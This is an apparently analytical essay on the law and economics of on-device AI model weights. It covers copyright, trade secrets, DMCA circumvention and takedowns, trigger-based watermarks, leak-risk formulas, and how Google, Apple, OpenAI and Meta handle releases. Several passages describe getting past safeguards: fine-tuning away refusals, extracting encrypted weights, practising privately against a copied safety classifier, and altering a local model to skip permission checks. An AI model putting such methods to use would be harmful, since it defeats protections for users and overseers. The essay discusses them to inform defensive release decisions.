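The best argument that copyright covers weights is an analogy to ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court held that copyright covers a program's compiled code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Like weights, compiled code is hard for people to read and is generated automatically. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes an earlier version of the weights. This seems right for most of a model's training, but it is a little less convincing for a model that people have fine-tuned on thousands of examples they wrote themselves.

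Developers could instead claim that the weights are a compilation of their training data, since US law protects a creative selection of material. But they collect most of their text automatically from the web, which involves little creative selection, and they generally don't own the text. Developers could also train a model to memorize text they do own, then claim that anyone who copies the weights copies that text. That argument would be awkward for companies now defending themselves against publishers who say that models contain copies of their work.

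Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also says weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. It says patents are unlikely too, because patent law doesn't cover bare numbers. No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights, and the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance was about outputs, not weights.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty, a photo agency, claimed before the UK High Court that the weights of an image generator infringed its copyright. According to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*, the court rejected the claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The decision did not settle whether a developer holds copyright in its own model's weights.

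British law gives developers an extra argument for copyright in weights, because it grants copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. AIMultiple reports that in March 2026 the UK government proposed removing this protection, but it remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

EU law has a separate *database right* that rewards investment and doesn't require creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that it can cover weights. But the Database Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. The right also generally belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so a US developer might not have it even if weights qualified.

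### Trade secrets

US and EU trade secret law protects valuable information that isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Selling a product to millions of people doesn't automatically end that protection. Software companies, for example, sell compiled programs and still treat the source code as a trade secret.

Weights are a harder case, because each customer receives the whole secret in encrypted form. A court would probably look at how difficult it was to extract the weights. Encryption helps the developer even if someone breaks it, because it shows that the developer tried to keep the weights secret. The developer would have much more trouble claiming secrecy for an unencrypted file that anyone could copy from a browser's folder.

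A buyer who extracts the weights has a good defence to a trade secret claim. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also permits people to take apart a product they lawfully have, unless they are under a valid legal duty not to. A licence could create that duty, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard terms can do so in the United States, where the freedom to reverse engineer helps keep state trade secret law from conflicting with federal patent law.

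If the buyer acted unlawfully, the company could also be liable, provided it knew or should have known how the buyer got the weights. A page that describes the file as extracted from a named laptop is a strong hint, and a letter from the developer would make it hard to claim ignorance. A court could then order the company to stop using the model, which may matter more to the developer than damages.

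The host is harder to sue in the United States, where Section 230 protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The law's exception for intellectual property probably doesn't cover claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. An EU host can lose its protection if it learns that a file is illegal and leaves it up.

Developers who claim their weights as a trade secret have to act before too many people have the file. After the DVD-copying program DeCSS appeared online, the association that licensed the discs' encryption sued people in California for posting it, arguing that the program revealed a trade secret. In 2004, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a state appeals court overturned an order against one of them because DeCSS had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer may still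 have a claim against the buyer who published it but will have difficulty stopping everyone else.

### Breaking the encryption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools for doing so. The film studios used the ban on distributing tools against the magazine *2600* over DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The buyer here also broke encryption, so section 1201 seems an obvious law for the developer to use.

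But if weights have no copyright, the section doesn't protect a file that contains only weights. A developer might get around this by encrypting the weights together with the software that runs them, which is probably copyrighted because people wrote it. The buyer would then have to unlock a copyrighted work to reach the weights.

That might not be enough in every court, because courts disagree on whether the bypass must be connected to copyright infringement. One appeals court required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but another court rejected that requirement in a 2010 case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. If the section applies, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each bypass. The host and the company would probably not be liable under it, because they bypassed nothing and a model isn't a tool for breaking encryption.

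The law has exceptions for people who bypass protection to make compatible software or to test security. A separate exemption, which officials must renew every three years, covers good-faith security research. A researcher who extracted a model to show that its protection was weak might qualify. Publishing the whole model would go well beyond what compatibility or security work requires.

Removing a model's refusals is legally different from breaking its encryption. Henderson and Lemley report that the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that neither getting around a model's guardrails nor fine-tuning them away counts as circumvention under section 1201. They also doubt that either counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court has held that users exceed authorized access under that law only when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, and someone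 with a downloadable model already has access to all of it. A buyer who decrypts a file on their own laptop could make a similar argument, though the encryption makes it weaker.

The EU's counterpart to section 1201, in a 2001 directive, covers copyrighted works and databases protected by the database right. If weights qualified for that right, breaking their encryption could be unlawful in the EU even if they had no copyright. Under the directive, this protection should not hinder research into cryptography, and the right to decompile software for compatibility remains in place. The directive has no general exception for security research.

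### Takedown requests

Developers have mostly asked hosts to remove files instead of suing. In March 2023, after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent copyright notices about unofficial copies. Henderson and Lemley say Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. By late 2024, the two knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use.

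Anthropic also sent copyright notices after more than half a million lines of Claude Code's source code leaked. Its legal basis was firmer than Meta's, at least for the human-written code, which copyright clearly covers. Despite the notices, TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* reports, the leaked code continued to spread across thousands of pages on GitHub.

These notices can work even when the copyright is doubtful. Under US law, a host that promptly removes a file after a valid notice avoids liability for copyright infringement. If the uploader objects, the host normally restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Hugging Face's process refers to the same 14-day limit, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. But an uploader who objects has to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court, and someone who broke a licence to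 extract a model may prefer to stay anonymous.

There seems to be no public report of Google or Apple asking a host to remove a reposted on-device model. Either company could have done so privately, since not every host publishes the requests it receives. One reposted copy of Gemini Nano, *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, was still on Hugging Face in November 2025, more than a year after Google released the version of Chrome it came from. Google may not care much about that model, given that Hassabis thinks such models might as well be open.

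### What a watermark can prove

To sue a company for reusing its weights, a developer has to show that the company's product runs on the developer's model, but the company may keep the weights encrypted or on its own servers. A *watermark*, which is a hidden change that makes a model respond unusually to secret inputs, can help.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, built a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to models inside finished Android apps. It works in four steps:

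1. It extracts the model from the app.
2. It rebuilds the model in a form that allows changes to the weights.
3. It changes some weights so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in part of an image.
4. It puts the altered model back into the app.

If a suspicious app appears later, the store sends it images with the trigger and compares the answers with its records. The store doesn't need to see the app's weights.

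The researchers tried the tool on 403 apps from Google Play and watermarked 327 of them, or 81%. In laboratory tests on three common image classifiers, their method's watermark success rate was above 80% on all three, and it reduced accuracy less than the alternatives did. The tool has to extract each model before marking it, so an attacker with similar skills could probably copy models from about as many of those apps.

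A match can be very strong evidence. Suppose that an unrelated model has a probability $p$ of giving the chosen answer to one trigger by chance. If the store tries $n$ triggers, the probability of at least $k$ matches is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

For a model that picks among ten answers, $p$ might be 0.1. The chance of 16 or more matches in 20 tries is then about 3 in 10 trillion. This assumes that the tries are independent, but a small square might push many classifiers towards the same answer, so a developer should also test the triggers on unrelated models and show the court that those models don't respond the same way.

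Courts may accept a model's responses to prompts as evidence that it memorized protected works. A court in Munich did so in a case against the AI music generator Suno, although the organization that sued had never seen the weights.

The watermark shows where the company's model came from, but not who extracted it, unless each laptop has its own mark. It also gives the developer no legal rights, so the developer could prove that the company uses its weights and still lose because nobody owns a copyright in them.

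A company could add its own watermark and claim that the developer copied from it. Huang and colleagues say this overwriting leaves the original mark detectable. The company's copy would then contain both marks, while the developer could produce an older copy with only its own, so dated records are important. But Huang and colleagues' experiments covered image classifiers. A language model would need triggers in text, and the mark would also have to survive the company's fine-tuning.

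### Whom the law deters

Legal uncertainty may still deter a company from using a leaked model. The company can be found and sued, it has money to lose, and a lawsuit would be expensive even if it won. Its customers and investors may also ask whether it has the right to use the model. It can usually choose an open-weight model of similar quality with a clear licence instead, so a leaked model would have to be much better to justify the risk.

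Hosts are also fairly easy to persuade, because they gain little from defending a stranger's upload and can avoid most of the risk by deleting it. Deletion makes the model harder to find, which probably stops many casual users.

Legal action is much less effective against an anonymous buyer. The developer has to identify the person before it can sue, and the person may live in a country where a US judgment has little effect. File-sharing networks have no central host to receive a takedown notice.

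People who misuse the model are unlikely to worry about its licence. Someone who runs romance scams already risks prison for fraud, so a possible contract claim does little to deter them. Henderson and Lemley argue that governments should ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms. They point to San Francisco's city attorney, who in 2024 sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. Such laws apply whether the user leaked, downloaded or rented the model, but the authorities still have to find the user, often after the harm is done.

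Licence terms may deter careful researchers more than criminals. Henderson and Lemley warn that terms against removing safety measures discourage good-faith research, and Simon opened none of Apple's model files because the licence bars reverse engineering. If researchers obey such terms, outsiders will learn less about how an altered copy could behave, while anyone who ignores the licence can test one freely.

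## Choosing which model to ship

Legal action can't undo a leak, so a developer has to weigh the possible damage before it ships a model. As before, let B be the benefit of shipping, H the harm if the weights became public, and q the probability that they do. If the developer could host the same model on servers instead, B should include only what it and its users gain from running the model on devices: offline use, more privacy, shorter delays and a smaller server bill, minus the cost of delivering updates. If those could be private servers like Apple's, B should exclude much of the privacy gain.

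The developer may also lose money if other companies can use its model for free. Let V be that lost commercial value. The developer should ship the model on devices only if

$$B > q\,(H+V)$$

H covers only the harm that public weights would make possible beyond what people can already do with the hosted model and other models they can download.

### Planning for a certain leak

If q is 1, the developer should ship only if B is greater than H + V. An open-weight release also makes the weights public for certain, so the developer faces the same question about harm and needs the same evidence to answer it. It has to test copies of the model with the refusals trained away, and it can't count encryption or the licence as a safeguard.

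The commercial side differs a little. A company with lawyers will usually avoid a leaked model but may happily build a product on one with a permissive licence. Publishing therefore costs the developer some extra commercial value, E. It also brings a benefit, P, because outsiders write apps for the model and improve it. A developer that has already decided to ship should publish as well if

$$P > E + (1-q)\,H$$

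The last term is the harm that publishing adds in cases where the weights would otherwise have stayed private. It is zero when q is 1, because the developer has already accepted that harm by shipping.

### An example with three models

The amounts in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars over two years. The 3-billion-parameter model is a phone assistant, and the 20-billion-parameter one also handles images and sound. The frontier model has advanced hacking skills, and in this example some customers own computers that can run it.

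| | 3 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over hosting, B | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Added public harm, H | 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lost commercial value, V | 10 | 150 | 20,000 |
| Break-even leak probability, B/(H + V) | Over 100% | 80% | 1% |
| Decision if q = 100% | Ship | Host | Host |
| Decision if q = 50% | Ship | Ship | Host |

The developer should ship the small assistant whatever the value of q, even if the model is sure to leak. Hosting it would be better only if H rose from 5 to more than 140, for example because altered copies let criminals steal over $135 million more.

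For the 20-billion-parameter model, the decision depends on q and on whose losses the developer counts. If the developer ignored H, the loss of 100 that strangers would bear, it would ship the model even when it expected a leak, because its gain of 200 is greater than its own loss of 150.

The developer could also ship the small assistant and host the larger model. If the two would mostly do the same jobs on a phone, shipping the larger one gains only 50 more, while the loss from a leak is 235 greater. So even if the larger model passes the test on its own, it is the better one to ship only if q is below 50/235, or about 21%.

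The frontier model's H is a guess, based on a 1% chance that a leak leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion, but large errors in the inputs make little difference. If B were twice as large and both H and V were half as large, the break-even probability would still be only 4%. The answer would change if people could already download equally capable models, because H and V would both be smaller. Even then, an absolute limit on dangerous abilities might rule out the release.

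### When a lower probability is defensible

Checking whether the evidence supports a q below the break-even figure is easier than estimating q itself. A developer relying on the record of similar protections on other products would need about 300 of them, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a leak is below 1%. There aren't 300 well-protected language models on consumer devices, so nobody can support a figure that low.

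For a break-even of 80%, two surviving protections would be enough, because both would survive at most 4% of the time if the true figure were 80% or more. This assumes that skilled people tried to break both protections, that the two don't share a design, and that they lasted as long as the weights mattered. Even with these conditions, a modest amount of evidence can settle a case like the 20-billion-parameter model's, though not the frontier model's, which would need more evidence than anyone could realistically collect.

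A lower figure is also easier to justify for V than for H. A developer may reasonably gamble with its own revenue, but the people whom a leaked model might hurt never agreed to the bet. It could therefore treat the harm as certain and apply its honest estimate of q only to its own loss:

$$B > H + qV$$

With the numbers above, the developer would then ship the 20-billion-parameter model by itself if it thought q was below two-thirds.

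Protection can also help by delaying a leak. Suppose a leak is certain within two years and equally likely on any day, while the damage it could do falls steadily to zero over the first year as other developers catch up. There is a 50% chance that the leak comes in the second year and does no damage. If it comes in the first year, it does half the original damage on average. The expected loss is therefore a quarter of H + V, as if q were 25%. The developer would gain about $138 million from shipping the larger model, slightly less than the $146 million from shipping the smaller one. But the developer can't control when the leak happens or when others catch up, and protection can fail suddenly, as Denuvo's did.

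### Delaying the release

A developer can postpone a release to learn more about H. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of its open-weight model about a week before it was due. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Observador's *OpenAI atrasa lançamento de modelo de IA devido a testes de segurança* (2025). About three weeks later, OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, along with Wallace and colleagues' study of what a maliciously fine-tuned copy could do.

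A short delay like this can be worth a lot. Suppose the 20-billion-parameter model's H of 100 is an average, with an 80% chance that the true figure is 20 and a 20% chance that it is 420. A developer that expects a leak and has no smaller model to ship would host the model. A month of testing that revealed the true figure would cost about $8 million in lost gains, but there is an 80% chance that the developer would learn it could ship the model and come out $30 million ahead. After subtracting the lost gains, the delay is worth about $17 million on average, far more than the computing for basic tests would cost.

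The developer can host the model during a delay so that users don't have to go without it. Hosting also lets the developer begin with a small group. OpenAI first limited access to GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). A developer that plans to put a model on laptops later could do the same with a hosted version and see what people try to do with it.

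### Google publishes the model beneath Gemini Nano

Google has moved towards openness in stages. In May 2025, *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) said that Gemma 3n, a new open model, shared its architecture with the next Gemini Nano. In April 2026, Google based a closed model, Gemini Nano 4, on an open one, Gemma 4, with changes to make it run faster on phones.

This gives app developers an early start. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Nano 4. The first of those phones came out in August, so developers had about four months to prepare. Google gets this fairly large P by publishing weights that it expects to leak.

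In an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, Hassabis said no company has enough spare computing power to build two different frontier models at maximum size, which suggests why Google doesn't make a separate open model to match its best closed one. For now, Google has "made a decision to kind of unify" its open and on-device models at the smallest size, where the weights are vulnerable anyway, so one model can serve both purposes. He also hopes as many people as possible will build on it, and says Google will too. He put downloads of the new Gemma at around 40 million in two and a half weeks.

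The vulnerability argument is sound for a model that Google has already decided to ship, because Google then has little left to lose by publishing it. But the argument doesn't show that the model is safe to ship. A developer that skipped the question about H could use the same argument to justify publishing a dangerous model.

It also doesn't explain Google's larger open models. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) describes the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters as aimed at developers' own hardware and consumer graphics cards, so nobody could extract them from a phone. Google gave a different reason for the permissive licence on the whole family. According to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, two Google managers wrote that they were responding to feedback and wanted developers to build "without restrictive barriers".

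Google gives up some control in return. Kundu notes in *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required* that Gemma 3 had a custom licence with strict usage policies, whereas Gemma 4's Apache licence requires little more than attribution. Google can no longer use licence terms against someone who misuses the model, and rival phone makers can put the model in their own products. Gemini Nano 4's weights are also harder to disguise because its base model is open. Google keeps its training data, its methods and the frontier Gemini models, so V is probably small.

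### Apple keeps its device models closed

Apple gives no reason in its announcement for keeping the weights closed. It cites privacy as the reason for running its models only on its own devices and on Private Cloud Compute, but that doesn't explain why it keeps the weights to itself. Apple says it doesn't train on users' private data, so publishing AFM 3 Core shouldn't reveal anything about its customers. Its agreement with Google may be one reason, since Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine the models and Google might object to Apple publishing the weights.

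Apple gets some of the benefits of openness another way. Since 2025, its Foundation Models framework has let app developers use the on-device model directly (Apple, 2025). Apps that use the framework work only on Apple's hardware, which benefits Apple as a hardware seller. But Apple gives up the improvements that outsiders might make to an open model, and it learns less about how an altered copy would behave.

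A leak of AFM 3 Core would do most of the harm of an open-weight release but bring Apple little of the benefit. Apple would still lose less commercially than if it had published the model, because other phone makers would be wary of using a stolen copy. For a model this small, both the missed benefit and the avoided loss are probably modest.

Core Advanced, with 20 billion parameters, is harder to judge. Apple's decision to ship it may still be right, even though the invented model of the same size did badly in the example. It came last in Simon's math tests, but the real H may be far below 100. Apple hasn't published the tests that would show this. If it has only measured how often the official copy refuses harmful requests, it doesn't know H either.

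Keeping the strongest models on servers costs Apple money, and its users face daily limits and lose some features when they're offline. But it also lets Apple withdraw or change those models for everyone at once.

### OpenAI and Meta publish separate models

OpenAI hosts GPT-6 Astra and has published the weights of the much weaker gpt-oss. Meta likewise still hosts its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, but in August 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the Apache licence. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from a much larger model, then compressed it from more than 55 GB to under 20 GB so that it runs on a Mac or on a PC with one consumer graphics card.

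Glimmer scored 35 on a broad index of ability, and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). A gap that large keeps V low, since few of Meta's paying customers would switch to Glimmer. H also looks low, because Alibaba's open Qwen3.6, which has 27 billion parameters, was already available and scored 38.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says he supports open models because they give more people access to advanced AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it (Mint, *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). A year earlier, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Altman's stated reason for releasing OpenAI's model was that he was confident people would do great things with it.

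A separate model has a safety advantage over a compressed copy of the flagship. The developer can choose its training data and the examples from its teacher model with publication in mind, and leave out subjects that the hosted model needs to cover. If someone finds a dangerous ability in the hosted model, the published one may not have it. But the developer has to train and test two sets of models, and customers who need to keep their data on their own machines get the weaker model.

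Meta provides less evidence on harm than OpenAI did. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the document that accompanies the weights, rates chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". It gives hacking and loss of control the same rating but marks both as "inferred", which presumably means that Meta reasoned from other results instead of testing for them directly. Hacking deserves a direct test because the model is designed to write code and use software tools.

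Meta also plans to make its release decisions less dependent on its own judgement. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. The board could matter soon, because in August Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. That release would come much closer to giving away the flagship than Glimmer did, so Glimmer's small V and H are a poor guide to the values for the new release.

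### Features, adapters, prompts and filters

Several features on a phone usually share one model, so the most demanding local feature determines how capable that model has to be. A developer that wants its phones to proofread, summarize and carry out long coding tasks may put a far stronger model on every device just for the coding. It could instead run the coding feature in the cloud and ship a smaller model for the others. Hassabis suggests a similar split for household robots, which would process what they see and hear locally and call a frontier model in the cloud only in certain circumstances.

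The model's owner may be able to read everything that ships alongside it, including:

- **Adapters.** These are the LoRA weights for each feature. For a weight matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, a typical adapter might store 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as the matrix itself. It is therefore easy to copy and share. An adapter trained on a hospital's records or a company's private code could reveal some of that material. Apple's adapters for editing images belong to a server model, so users don't receive them.
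- **System prompts.** These are standing instructions that an app adds before the user's text. A developer should write them as if customers will read them, and should never include passwords, keys or details of unreleased products.
- **Safety classifiers.** Someone who copies a filter can practise against it in private, as researchers did with SafetyCore.

Whether a filter is safe to ship on the device depends on whom it protects. A scam detector protects the phone's owner, who has no reason to remove it. Scammers can still use their own phones to work out which messages get past it, so the developer needs to update it often. A filter meant to stop the owner from writing abusive messages is much weaker, because the owner can run the model without it.

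One of Chou and Chang's sample prompts asks the on-device model to decide whether a comment meets a discussion site's guidelines and, if not, to give the reason. On the commenter's phone, this is a helpful warning before posting, but a developer could easily make the mistake of relying on it alone. The commenter can read the instructions, change the answer or skip the check, so the site has to check the comment again on its server.

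If an app lets a local model send payments or open other people's files, the bank or file server must enforce the limits, because someone can alter the model to ignore any instruction to ask permission first.

### When to decide again

The number of parameters is a poor guide to when to reconsider which model to ship. AFM 3 Core has about as many parameters as the model it replaced, yet Apple's graders preferred its text answers on 45.6% of prompts and the older model's on 23.3%. Labels can also understate how many parameters a model has. Google's Gemma 3n models had 5 and 8 billion parameters but used about as much memory as models with 2 and 4 billion.

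A developer should repeat its tests whenever it changes the base model, the teacher model or the training data, even if the product's name and size stay the same. Each update, even an unannounced one, releases new weights that the developer may never get back. The developer should also review any new tools, because a model that could only answer questions last year may now be able to search the web and run programs.

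The answer can change in either direction. When a stronger open-weight model appears, H and V may fall enough for the developer to ship a model it used to host. New fine-tuning methods can raise H without any change to the model. If H for the small assistant in the example rose from 5 to 500, its break-even probability would fall from over 100% to about 29%, and a developer that expected a leak would have to move it to a server.

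Hassabis's forecast makes this more pressing, because if he is right about how fast small models catch up, phones could hold some of today's most closely guarded abilities by late 2027. The forecast may not apply to hacking, which takes long sequences of steps that small models still handle badly. But Google's policy of openly releasing its smallest models depends on those models staying fairly harmless, and a developer that follows the same policy needs to be willing to stop open releases when that is no longer true.
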